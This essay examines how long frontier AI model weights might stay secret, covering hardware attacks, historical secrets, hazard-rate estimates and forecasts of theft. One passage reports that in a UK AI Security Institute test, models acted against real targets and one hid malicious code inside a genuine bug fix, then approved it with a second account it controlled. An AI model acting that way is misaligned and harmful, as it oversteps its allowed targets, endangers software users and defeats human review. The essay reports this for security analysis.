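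The protection could still fail if the approved software has a flaw or if an attacker can physically handle the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on servers with Intel and AMD processors. They attached a device that cost less than $1,000 to the memory and extracted the keys used to sign the statements. An ordinary criminal would have trouble getting into the data centre, but an intelligence agency might recruit a technician who works there.

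Anthropic described ten controls in February, and none of them is encryption in use. The company called them "notable" controls rather than a complete list, so it may use the technique without saying so. It has good reason to use it, because it offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and those companies' employees run the machines.

### How AI changes the contest

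AI models can help a developer find weaknesses in its defences before a thief does. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software (Fortune, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview later found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* notes that Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this. Mythos became better at both fixing and exploiting flaws because its general programming ability improved.

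The developers of the best models have one real advantage over attackers. They can spend months using those models to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker has anything as good. But the flaws they find still have to be fixed, and a data centre runs software from many suppliers, who each have to produce a patch that someone then has to install.

Attackers have done a lot with weaker models. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that one person could now use AI to run a hacking campaign that would once have required a state. Suspected government groups, criminals and spyware companies were among those misusing its models. According to Anthropic (2026), none of the cases involved its strongest models, apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic can close the accounts of people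 it catches, but it cannot stop someone who runs an open-weight model.

This makes RAND's scale harder to apply than it was in 2024, because RAND defined its classes of attacker partly by how many skilled people they had. If AI lets ten people do the work of a hundred, a criminal gang may now be as dangerous as the routine government operation RAND assigned to level 4. A company that has changed nothing since 2024 would then be less secure than it was, even if it still meets every requirement for level 3.

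In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute accidentally showed what an automated attack might look like. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with the models' usual safeguards off and internet access on. ai.rud.is reports that models acted against real targets in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, a model picked the wrong target and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source program. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change.

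Requiring two people to approve a change doesn't help if one attacker can pose as both. Anthropic's two-person rule for its weights makes this harder, because each employee needs a physical key and an approved laptop. But AI companies also run open-source software that strangers help write, so an attacker may be able to use that software to get into their computers and bypass the rule.

### Could a company keep out a superpower?

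Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for stronger security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years, and thought the leading American companies guarded their secrets little better than ordinary start-ups. He argued that if China stole the methods or the weights, the United States would lose its lead, and with it the extra time it could use to make powerful systems safe. He wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, strict vetting, and researchers working in rooms built for handling state secrets. He thought a company could not do this without the government's help, and that the work had to start immediately because it would take years.

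In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that companies should keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but considered protection against a superpower implausible. One reason they gave was that the leading American companies depend on Chinese researchers and would lose a great deal of talent by excluding them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

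They also doubted that perfect secrecy was desirable. In their plan, the great powers deter one another from racing to build an AI far beyond human ability, because each could sabotage a rival's project. For this to work, each side must know roughly what the other is doing. A government that could not see into a rival's project might assume the worst and attack it.

History favors Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's side of the argument about feasibility. Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb despite wartime security, and the NSA and the CIA, which would presumably advise AI companies on reaching level 5, both lost their own hacking tools. Root keys have been kept secret much more successfully, but they are far easier to guard than weights.

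Imperfect security can still be worth having. At level 4, a company could expect to defeat a routine operation by an intelligence agency, so a government that wanted the weights would have to make stealing them one of its top priorities. Few governments could mount such an operation, and those that could would be able to run only a few at a time. The argument that protection against a superpower is implausible is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on level 5, and a weak reason to stay at level 3.

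A more serious obstacle to level 4 is that the necessary measures could slow a company's research. Rosen said that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more carefully and restricting what employees can see, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A company that did this alone would fall behind competitors that did not. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would at least slow all American developers together, though not their Chinese competitors. Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified warnings about threats and lend them its experts.

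Better protection for weights would not necessarily undermine the deterrence plan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. To judge whether a rival's project is dangerous, a government needs to know roughly how large the project's data centres are and what its models can do, but it does not need a copy of the weights. A developer could guard its weights as strictly as Aschenbrenner wanted while its government let other countries inspect the data centres or see the results of safety tests. His proposal to isolate research completely would be harder to reconcile with the deterrence plan, because it would hide the progress that rival governments most want to follow.

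## What makes secrets end sooner or later

Chinese potters kept Europeans from making porcelain for centuries, while the weights of NovelAI's image generator leaked three days after its launch. These two secrets differ in so many ways that comparing them explains very little about why one lasted longer. It is better to compare secrets that have more in common, although even those never differ in only one way.

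### Four pairs of cases

The atomic bomb and stealth aircraft were both expensive American military projects, and rivals got technical details of each years before they had a working weapon of their own. The Soviet Union still needed uranium and factories, and China needed better engines and more precise manufacturing. China took about thirty years longer, partly because it started late and partly because what it lacked was harder to speed up. A government can get uranium faster by sending more prisoners to mine it, as Stalin did, but it has no similar way to shorten the years of practice needed to build a good jet engine. The chips needed to run stolen weights are more like uranium, since a determined buyer can usually get some.

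Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis were both mathematical ideas that government codebreakers knew by 1974. Outsiders took about nine years longer to publish differential cryptanalysis, probably because fewer of them were working on that problem. People who expected strangers to communicate by computer needed a way for them to share keys, and Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, was looking for one independently of Diffie and Hellman. But hardly anyone outside government was trying to break ciphers like DES. In AI, thousands of researchers are trying to match the best models. This shortens the time until a rival develops the same capability, but it does not expose anyone's weights.

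Hacking tools and root keys are both small files that a rival state would want and could use as soon as it copied them. The NSA and the CIA lost hacking tools, but nobody is known to have stolen a trusted root key. An agency has to give its tools to many programmers and operators, then send them into an enemy's computers, where the enemy may find them. Staff rarely need a root key, and it never leaves its device. Model weights fall between the two, because a company never has to send them to a rival but does have to keep them loaded on thousands of chips day and night.

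Outsiders could learn less by looking at porcelain than by looking at a spinning jenny. A cup did not show how hot the kiln had been, but a carpenter who saw a jenny could build one. The Chamberlens' forceps were as easy to copy as a jenny, but the family hid them, so outsiders saw the baby and not the instrument. AI companies also choose what to show. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its answers and speed. They add that the idea of a reasoning model is easy to spot, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. None of this reveals the weights, although rivals can still distil the model by training their own on its answers.

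### How the factors apply to weights

A factor can make theft more likely without helping a rival train its own model, so the table separates the two.

| Factor | Effect on when the weights leak | Effect on when a rival has an equal model | Do the historical cases agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people and machines have access | Sooner | Little | No |
| The secret is valuable to rivals | Sooner | Sooner | Partly |
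| Rivals know the thing is possible | Little | Sooner | Mostly |
| A copy is enough | Sooner | Sooner, if someone steals it | Yes |
| Users need scarce inputs, such as chips | Little | Later | Partly |
| Staff move to rivals | Slightly sooner | Sooner | No |
| Leakers face penalties | Probably later | Little | No |

The number of people with access is a poor guide to how long a secret will last. Bletchley Park had more staff than Los Alamos had scientists, yet its work stayed secret from the public for decades, while Los Alamos had at least four spies. Dividing up knowledge helped at Bletchley, but it would do little to protect an AI company's model weights, because one person who can copy the whole file is enough to leak them. Software can also widen access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant may show employees restricted information they could not have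 opened themselves.

A secret's value can shorten its life by attracting thieves, or lengthen it by making the holder more careful. Steel minimills gave away most of their know-how, yet one of them protected its most profitable rolling technique for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an AI research insight is and how easy it is to defend.

Knowing that something is possible helps only a rival that is trying to do it. France knew from 1952 that hydrogen bombs worked, but it made little effort to build one until 1966. AI companies are already trying as hard as they can, and they can test a competitor's model on the day of its release. A company can hide what a model can do by not releasing it, but probably only for months.

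Stolen weights are also easy to check, because a copy is enough. An air force can hide a spy plane's true maximum altitude among several false reports, and an enemy may have no easy way to tell which is right. Soviet scientists had the same problem with the stolen bomb documents. But a thief who runs a stolen model for an hour will know whether it is any good. A terabyte-sized decoy file might still be useful if copying it kept the thief busy while the company's alarms went off.

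Scarce inputs delayed the Soviet bomb, but they did not stop SMIC from making fairly advanced chips without EUV machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the chips, data or engineers to use a stolen training method can sell it to someone who has them. A thief can also sell stolen weights or post them online. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many copies of a stolen model a country can run, but does little to stop the weights from spreading.

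Workers who moved between countries took the water frame to America and the centrifuge to Pakistan. Yet China worked out the two-stage hydrogen bomb without hiring anyone who had built one. An engineer who leaves an AI company can't memorise its model's weights, but will remember how the company trained the model and perhaps how it protects the weights. Employers usually use contracts and lawsuits to stop former staff from sharing what they know. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions that former Soviet scientists were instead given incentives not to work on nuclear technology.

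The evidence on penalties is the most confusing. American law allowed the death penalty for passing defence secrets to a foreign government in wartime, but that did not stop the Los Alamos spies. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act, Bletchley's staff faced only two years in prison for an ordinary unauthorised disclosure. Dobson's *Rethinking US insider disclosures* reports that some American insiders who exposed questionable conduct received severe sentences, while senior officials who had mishandled secrets more seriously were punished lightly. Penalties probably discourage careless or greedy employees more than committed ones, and they hardly affect a hacker who never leaves a friendly country. Self-interest can also protect secrets, as it did for the Chamberlens. AI employees who own shares in their company have good reason to protect its weights.

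### Governments and companies as keepers of secrets

In 2019, members of an online forum about AI risk asked whether governments or companies had been better at keeping powerful technical secrets, because they wanted to know which should develop dangerous technology. They also thought a developer with a twelve-month lead could use that time to work on safety only if its rivals did not learn its methods first.

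The most detailed answer was that governments keep secrets longer than companies, but its author would not go much above 80 per cent confidence without hard data. The author argued that governments can investigate leaks and send people to prison, while companies can usually only sue. Another participant added that governments have produced most of the powerful secrets and protect many that have no commercial use. That would explain why governments have more secrets, but not why each one should last longer.

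The evidence was very thin. Participants had spent about a day on the question, and one set of conclusions followed a half-hour conversation. Their examples of company secrets included a way of making unusually smooth ball bearings, which belonged to a friend's grandfather who employed only two people, and Google's driverless-car technology, over which Uber settled for $245 million. Nobody listed comparable secrets with their start and end dates. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher still included a review of historical attempts to control security information among their open research questions.

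The point about prison was also out of date. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) explains that the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing a company's trade secrets a federal crime. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, under this act. Governments still have an advantage in investigating people, especially before hiring them.

Governments also have far more people to watch. In 2019 about 4.2 million Americans held security clearances, roughly one in 80 people in the country. Hathaway, who once worked as a lawyer at the Pentagon, argues that officials classify so much that they protect the important secrets less well. James Bruce goes further in *Is the Classified Information Paradigm Beyond Repair?* and calls the government "demonstrably unable" to protect its classified information. He was writing after the enormous leaks by the soldier Chelsea Manning and the NSA contractor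 Edward Snowden, which may have made the system look worse than it usually is.

Hathaway cites the Coca-Cola recipe as proof that a company can keep a secret without a classification system. The example favors her case, because a competitor with the recipe would still lack the brand and so has less reason to steal it. She also describes how Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Boeing, gave China information about the Space Shuttle and other projects for decades. Prosecutors did not allege in any of the charges against him that the documents were classified. She argues that the American classification system misses much of the information most worth protecting, because private companies hold it. Model weights are now an obvious example of such information.

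How long a secret lasts seems to depend less on who owns it than on what the owner has to do with it. Trenchant lost hacking tools just as the NSA and the CIA did, and Microsoft lost a sign-in key while other private companies kept their root keys safe. Governments appear to have a better record overall partly because they can leave a secret in a vault, whereas most companies have to sell something based on theirs. If a government took over a frontier model and offered it to millions of people, it would face many of the same risks as the company did.

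### Are secrets ending sooner than they used to?

In 2015, Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's 2013 review of intelligence practices, gave three main reasons for thinking intelligence secrets were coming out much sooner than they used to.

Computing and the internet have made secrets end sooner. Leakers used to need a newspaper, and the government could sometimes talk editors out of publishing. The *New York Times* had a story about warrantless wiretapping before the November 2004 election but held it until December 2005. Now a leaker can post the files directly. The public can also piece together small clues, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

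Swire's second reason was that agencies depend on technical workers who may not share the agencies' outlook. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies considered Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would call Snowden one. Some contractors gave secrets away by listing the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn while looking for work.

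His third reason was that spying methods had changed. During the Cold War, American agencies did much of their listening from posts outside Soviet territory, where the targets could not detect it. Breaking into a computer, by contrast, leaves traces. The targets also now use the same phones and software as everyone else, so more people feel entitled to know about the spying. The data may also belong to a small company with no experience of keeping government secrets. Instagram had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

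Aldrich and Moran (2019), in *Delayed Disclosure*, argue similarly about technology and contractors, and their summary of an earlier talk predicts that the trend will speed up. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, agrees that networks make secrets harder to keep, but finds it more surprising that there have not been dozens of leakers like Snowden. He takes their rarity as a sign that organisations are normally good at building security around trusted people.

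Several later cases fit Swire's argument. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks released American hacking tools in 2016 and 2017 without needing a newspaper to publish them. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman, shared classified documents with an online chat group, and some were in the news within weeks of being written. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, so the ease of posting files mattered more than any hostility to secrecy.

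Other cases fit poorly with the idea that the internet makes secrets end sooner. The TETRA radio ciphers stayed out of public view from 1995 to 2023, almost the whole history of the web. The internet also does not help anyone copy a root key out of a sealed device.

Swire gave examples but did not measure how long secrets had lasted. Examples can mislead because a recent secret that has already come out can only have lasted a short time. Suppose 5 per cent of surviving secrets come out every year. Those that began in 1976 and were exposed by 2026 would have lasted about 15 years on average, and those that began in 2016 less than five. Secrets would seem to be ending much sooner even though the rate of exposure had not changed. A fair test would compare the share of secrets from each period that came out within, say, ten years, but nobody seems to have collected the data.

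Cold War secrets were also kept from the public for longer than from the enemy, and Soviet spies got the design of the atomic bomb before the internet existed. Computers have clearly increased how much a spy can take. Chung hid Boeing documents inside newspapers to get them out of the building and kept more than 300,000 pages at home. As plain text, that many pages would fill about one gigabyte. Hathaway reports that a Chinese hacking group, whose alleged members American prosecutors charged in 2018, stole hundreds of gigabytes from dozens of organisations.

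Of Swire's reasons, the loss of gatekeepers matters most for weights, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked. Employees' attitudes may matter too, since many AI researchers believe in open software. But no one is known to have published a closed frontier model's weights out of conviction.

Swire advised officials to imagine every secret operation on the front page before approving it. Bad publicity is a small part of the harm stolen weights could do, so before training a model, an AI developer would need to ask whether it could accept a rival government or a criminal group having a copy.

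## Estimating how long weights will stay secret

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Any estimate of how often such thefts happen has to rely on other kinds of secrets, on only about four years without a reported theft, or on judgement. The table lists the other secrets. Times run from the date in the second column, and a dash means nobody has established a date or none applies.

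| Kind of secret | Example and starting date | First unauthorised copy | First rival capability | Public disclosure | Like weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft tool | Obstetric forceps, about 1600 | – | about 120 years | about 130 years | No |
| Machine | Water frame, 1769 | – | 10 years | – | No |
| Weapon design | American atomic bomb, July 1945 | 3 months, for a full description | 4 years | – | Only in who wants it |
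| Scientific idea | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, March 1951 | none confirmed | 4 years 8 months | 28 years 8 months | No |
| Codebreaking | Reading wartime Enigma, January 1940 | about 3 years | – | 34 years | No |
| Mathematical idea | Public-key cryptography, January 1970 | none known | 6 years 10 months | 6 years 10 months | No |
| Missile | Sidewinder, September 1953 | 5 years | 7 to 8 years | – | No |
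| Aircraft | F-117, in service October 1983 | 15 years 5 months at most | about 34 years | 5 years, for its existence | No |
| Company know-how | Typical new product | about 1 year | – | – | No |
| Software flaws | One private collection | – | – | half within 4.8 years | No, others can rediscover them |
| Training method | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | none known | 4 months | 4 months | No |
| Exploit | The NSA's EpMe, 2013 | about 1 year | about 1 year | – | Yes |
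| Offline key | Browsers' root keys, oldest from 1998 or earlier | none known | none known | none known | Yes, but easier to guard |
| Online key | Microsoft's sign-in key, 2016 | 7 years at most | 7 years at most | – | Yes |
| Shared weights | LLaMA, February 2023 | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | Yes, but outsiders had copies |
| Closed weights | GPT-4, trained by August 2022 | none known | 19 months | none | Yes |

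The last five rows matter most for theft, because anyone who copies one of these files can use it. Averaging how long they stayed secret would mean little, since two are still secret as far as anyone knows and Meta had already given LLaMA to outsiders. Microsoft's key is probably the closest match among the older cases because, like model weights, it had to stay in constant use.

When a rival will train an equally good model is a separate question. GPT-4 and o1 are better precedents for it than warplanes, because AI companies already have most of the chips and engineers they need.

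### A constant hazard

The simplest way to forecast theft is to assume that a developer's weights face a constant hazard, h, which is the average number of thefts expected per year. The chance of at least one theft within t years is then 1 − e<sup>−ht</sup>. If h is 0.2, the chance is 18 per cent within one year, 33 per cent within two and 63 per cent within five. The one-year chance is slightly below 20 per cent because h includes repeat thefts in the same year.

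Under this assumption, weights with a hazard of h per year stay secret for 1/h years on average. A hazard of 0.2 gives five years, which matches the Defense Science Board's 1970 guess for tightly held secrets. A hazard of 1 gives one year, the longest the board would rely on secrecy for vital information.

The following three calculations are illustrations. Their inputs are round numbers, and different inputs would change the answers a lot.

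**Illustration 1. How high could the hazard be?** Suppose four developers have each had weights worth stealing for nearly four years, or about 15 developer-years in total, without a theft. If the hazard were 0.2 a year, the chance of no theft would be e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5 per cent, so 0.2 is a 95 per cent upper limit. The true hazard could be much lower. At 0.046 a year, the chance of no theft would be 50 per cent.

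This limit assumes that every theft becomes public. If only 30 per cent did, the limit on all thefts would be 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67 a year at each developer, which is close to an even chance of a theft there in any year. The 30 per cent is a guess. Even if every theft eventually became public, but only after two years, the record of no known thefts would cover only about half of the 15 developer-years, and the limit would double to 0.4.

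**Illustration 2 (several developers).** If four developers each face an annual hazard of 0.2, their combined hazard is 0.8, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 55 per cent. A country that wants to keep all its companies' frontier models from a rival therefore has a harder task than any one company. Adding the hazards assumes that the thefts are unrelated. A flaw in software that all four companies use could lead to several thefts at once, and such clustering would bring the chance of at least one theft closer to the 18 per cent for a single developer.

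**Illustration 3: how much of its lead would a developer lose to theft?** Suppose a rival will match the model in six months without theft. If the hazard h is 0.2 a year, the chance that the rival steals the weights before then is 9.5 per cent. The developer loses whatever remains of the six months when the theft happens. If T is the lead in years, the average loss, including cases with no theft, is T − (1 − e<sup>−hT</sup>)/h, or about nine days.

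| Hazard per year | Chance of theft within a 6-month lead | Average lead lost | Chance of theft within a 12-month lead | Average lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.5% | 9 days | 18% | 34 days |
| 0.67 | 28% | 27 days | 49% | 99 days |
| 1 | 39% | 39 days | 63% | 134 days |

The average loss is nine days, but about nine times in ten the developer loses nothing, and otherwise it loses about three months. When the hazard is low, doubling the lead roughly quadruples the average loss, because a theft becomes twice as likely and the developer loses twice as much time when one happens.

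A six-month gap is within the range testers measured for open-weight and Chinese models in 2026, but the next gap may be longer. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, about nine months after Fable 5's release. Its forecasters had earlier expected an open-source model to match Claude Mythos in mid-December 2026 on average, with a 90 per cent range of May 2026 to May 2028. With a nine-month lead and a hazard of 0.2, the average loss would be about 20 days.

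### What the calculation leaves out

Counting days of lost lead makes sense when a rival steals weights to compete, but it is a bad measure of harm when a thief wants to attack somebody, because one attack with a stolen model could do more damage than months of lost lead. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, treats the loss of intellectual property as a smaller harm than the thief's ability to remove the model's safety training and the developer's loss of control over who uses the model.

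The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some idea of what depends on keeping weights closed. The institute asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic would be in 2028 if AI enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make influenza. They expected the risk to rise, but thought it would return close to its normal level if governments both required closed weights and safeguards against misuse for frontier models and made companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. If a thief posted the weights online, only the DNA companies' checks would still work.

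The calculation also assumes that a stolen model only saves the thief waiting time. But a model that speeds up AI research could also help the thief build its next model sooner. Suppose the thief's own model lets it do research at 1.5 times the old pace, and the stolen model would let it work at twice the old pace. In six months, the thief would do nine months' worth of research with its own model. With the stolen one, it might do twelve months' worth if it had enough chips, and it would keep the extra three months of progress after its own model caught up.

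The hazard probably won't stay constant. More valuable models attract more capable thieves, which raises it, while better security lowers it. When the hazard changes from year to year, the chance of theft depends on the sum of the yearly hazards. If the hazard is 0.1 in the first year and doubles each year, the total over three years is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, which gives a 50 per cent chance of theft. A constant hazard of 0.1 would give 26 per cent.

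### Why a model of conspiracies gives too low a figure

Another approach starts from the number of people who could leak the secret. David Robert Grimes, a physicist at Oxford, used it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to show that a fake moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could not have stayed secret. If each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Grimes used φ as the yearly hazard.

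He estimated p from three scandals.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic failures | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

A group of 2,000 insiders at an AI company would have a 0.8 per cent chance per year of exposing its secret at the lowest value of p, and about a 32 per cent chance at the highest.

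Grimes chose the low figure because he wanted to show that the big conspiracies would have failed even if people were extremely good at keeping secrets. He therefore counted the NSA's whole staff, although far fewer people knew about the surveillance. If only 3,000 knew, p would be ten times higher. Using the low figure to plan security would be reckless, because it could greatly understate the risk of a leak.

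The three scandals also ended when insiders told the public about conduct they thought was wrong, whereas a spy who copies weights would keep quiet. The low figure can be far too low for a secret that a foreign government badly wants. If 3,000 people at Los Alamos had access to secrets for three years, the low figure would predict 0.04 leaks. The Soviet Union had at least four spies in the laboratory, which is about a hundred times as many.

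Within days of publication, a commenter on the journal's website also pointed out a mathematical mistake in how Grimes treated conspiracies whose members gradually die (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). He had used the formula for a constant hazard when the hazard was falling, instead of adding up the hazard over time. For one conspiracy of 5,000 people, the calculated chance that the secret had come out by a given year rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

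Grimes accepted the point. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that correcting the mistake would raise the estimated chance of exposure, so the paper's conclusions would stand. He added that those conclusions relied on conspiracies of constant size. The 0.8 per cent figure also comes from the constant-size case, so the mistake does not affect it.

Other commenters objected that three scandals could not support a general value of p, especially when one estimate was more than fifty times the other two. Bauch answered that three estimates were better than none. For weights, the objection about sample size is the more damaging one. In the constant case, φ also can never exceed 1, so the formula gives even a secret known to a billion people a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year.

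### Forecasts of theft

*Security Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025) makes the most detailed public prediction. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race to build advanced AI. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and the American government finds out within a month. With the government's help, OpenBrain reaches level 5 security at the end of that year.

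As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the predicted theft, which the scenario places in early 2027. Dean's security forecast was close. He expected the leading American company to be at about level 3 by the end of 2026, and reviews reported that December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace the theft would happen in about early 2028, but progress has since sped up, which makes such a long delay less likely.

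Dean drew partly on polls of attendees at AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. The resulting 78 per cent is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of theft. The result is also compatible with a fairly low hazard. If four companies each faced a hazard of 0.034 a year, the chance of at least one theft before 2030 would be about 50 per cent.

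Ten people answered a second poll in January 2025. On average, they gave a 51 per cent chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include a foreign spy or someone acting under coercion, even if the government had tried to avoid it. They gave a 47 per cent chance that the government would discover a theft of weights within a month. Dean used a higher figure in his scenario because he expected officials to pay closer attention by 2027.

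He assumed that about 0.5 per cent of OpenBrain's employees with access to its research secrets were compromised at the end of 2024, roughly the rate he found for the most important people in the Manhattan Project. By December 2026 his figure was 1 per cent, or 20 of 2,000 people. With 2,000 insiders, Grimes's low figure implies less than one leak per century. The wartime rate is a better starting point for a company that a foreign intelligence service has made a priority, though nobody outside the companies and the security services knows whether 20 is close.

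A narrower question on the forecasting website Manifold is whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will announce before 2027 that hackers have stolen the weights of one of its models. In May 2026 the play-money market stood at 41 per cent. That seemed too high given the record, because over seven months it implies a hazard of announced thefts of about 0.23 a year at each company, above the upper limit of 0.2 from the first illustration. Trading bots argued for 18 or 25 per cent. One noted that for a Yes, hackers had to succeed, they had to take weights, and the company had to announce the theft. None of the four had announced such a theft by early December, so the market was very likely to resolve to No, though that would be only weak evidence that nobody had stolen anything.

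In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, put a 7 per cent chance on anyone confirming by the end of 2026 that the "swarm" in a July security incident at Hugging Face copied OpenAI weights. The site's *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* also included a broader question about whether anyone would steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030, but only six people had made a forecast, too few to be much use.

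An older forecast was right about one Meta model, but that model's good luck was evidently a poor guide to the next. On Metaculus, 57 people answered *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), about whether a large Meta model would leak or be stolen by the start of 2023. They put the chance at 1 per cent, and neither happened. Two months after that date, LLaMA, another Meta model, leaked a week after its announcement.

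The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading developer. A theft by human hackers would not count. The report will grade the prediction in 2027. Of the 69 predictions it had graded since 2018, 33 (48 per cent) came true in full. Those predictions covered subjects as varied as company takeovers and video games, so that rate is not a sensible estimate of this one's probability.

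### Toner's adaptation buffers

Even without a theft, others eventually build models as capable as today's best. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan for this instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone else's hands forever.

Her argument depends on the difference between the best model at any moment and a fixed level of ability. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it and a government can watch them. But once someone has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. RAND estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed $1 billion of computing to train would need about $16 million worth four years later, even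 if chips did not get cheaper.

Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability. In that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could, for example, help power and water companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She thinks the buffer can be lengthened by delaying the spread of the ability or by recognising earlier that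 it is coming.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about six months and predicts that this lead will last. The post is fairly optimistic that well-behaved closed models could use that time to prepare for dangerous open ones, but treats people who misuse them as a greater concern.

How much a theft would shorten the buffer depends on the thief. A government that keeps stolen weights to itself gains the ability early, while most criminals and terrorists still have to wait. If someone posts the weights online, the buffer ends that day for anyone with enough chips to run the model.

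People who want tighter security worry about safety work as well as misuse. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that if thieves could immediately take a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer could not put much effort into safety without falling behind. It says that levels 3 and 4, which companies' published plans aim for, are very inadequate for such models. It agrees that the strongest security, level 5, was not yet necessary when it wrote. But a company cannot switch to level 5 on the day it needs it, because the change takes a long time and rushing it would probably cost too much.

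Much of this is compatible with Toner's view. She limits her argument to misuse and says it does not apply to controlling the most advanced systems or to the risk of AI taking over. She also supports short delays, and says she has little disagreement with people who mainly want to stop China from stealing American models and give defenders more time. She objects to plans to restrict access indefinitely, such as the one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. She admits that her approach could fail if AI improved so fast that several new threats arrived at once.

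### Resilience or restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that limiting access to AI gains a few months at most, because rivals catch up and open-weight models follow close behind. To gain more time, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights, and might end up controlling which research people can publish.

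They also call this approach brittle because it relies on a single barrier, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it. They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Resilience spreads the defences out, with hospitals fixing their software, DNA companies screening orders, and researchers earning rewards for reporting flaws. These measures help whether an attacker uses a stolen model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

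Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have long worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a time teenagers could knock major websites offline, and schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas restricting a few companies can take a single order.

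Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can pose new dangers that even its developers did not expect. They say he believes this justifies government limits on what companies can sell. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, accepted the case for resilience but replied that temporary restrictions might be necessary "quite soon (or even yesterday)". The reader cited Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

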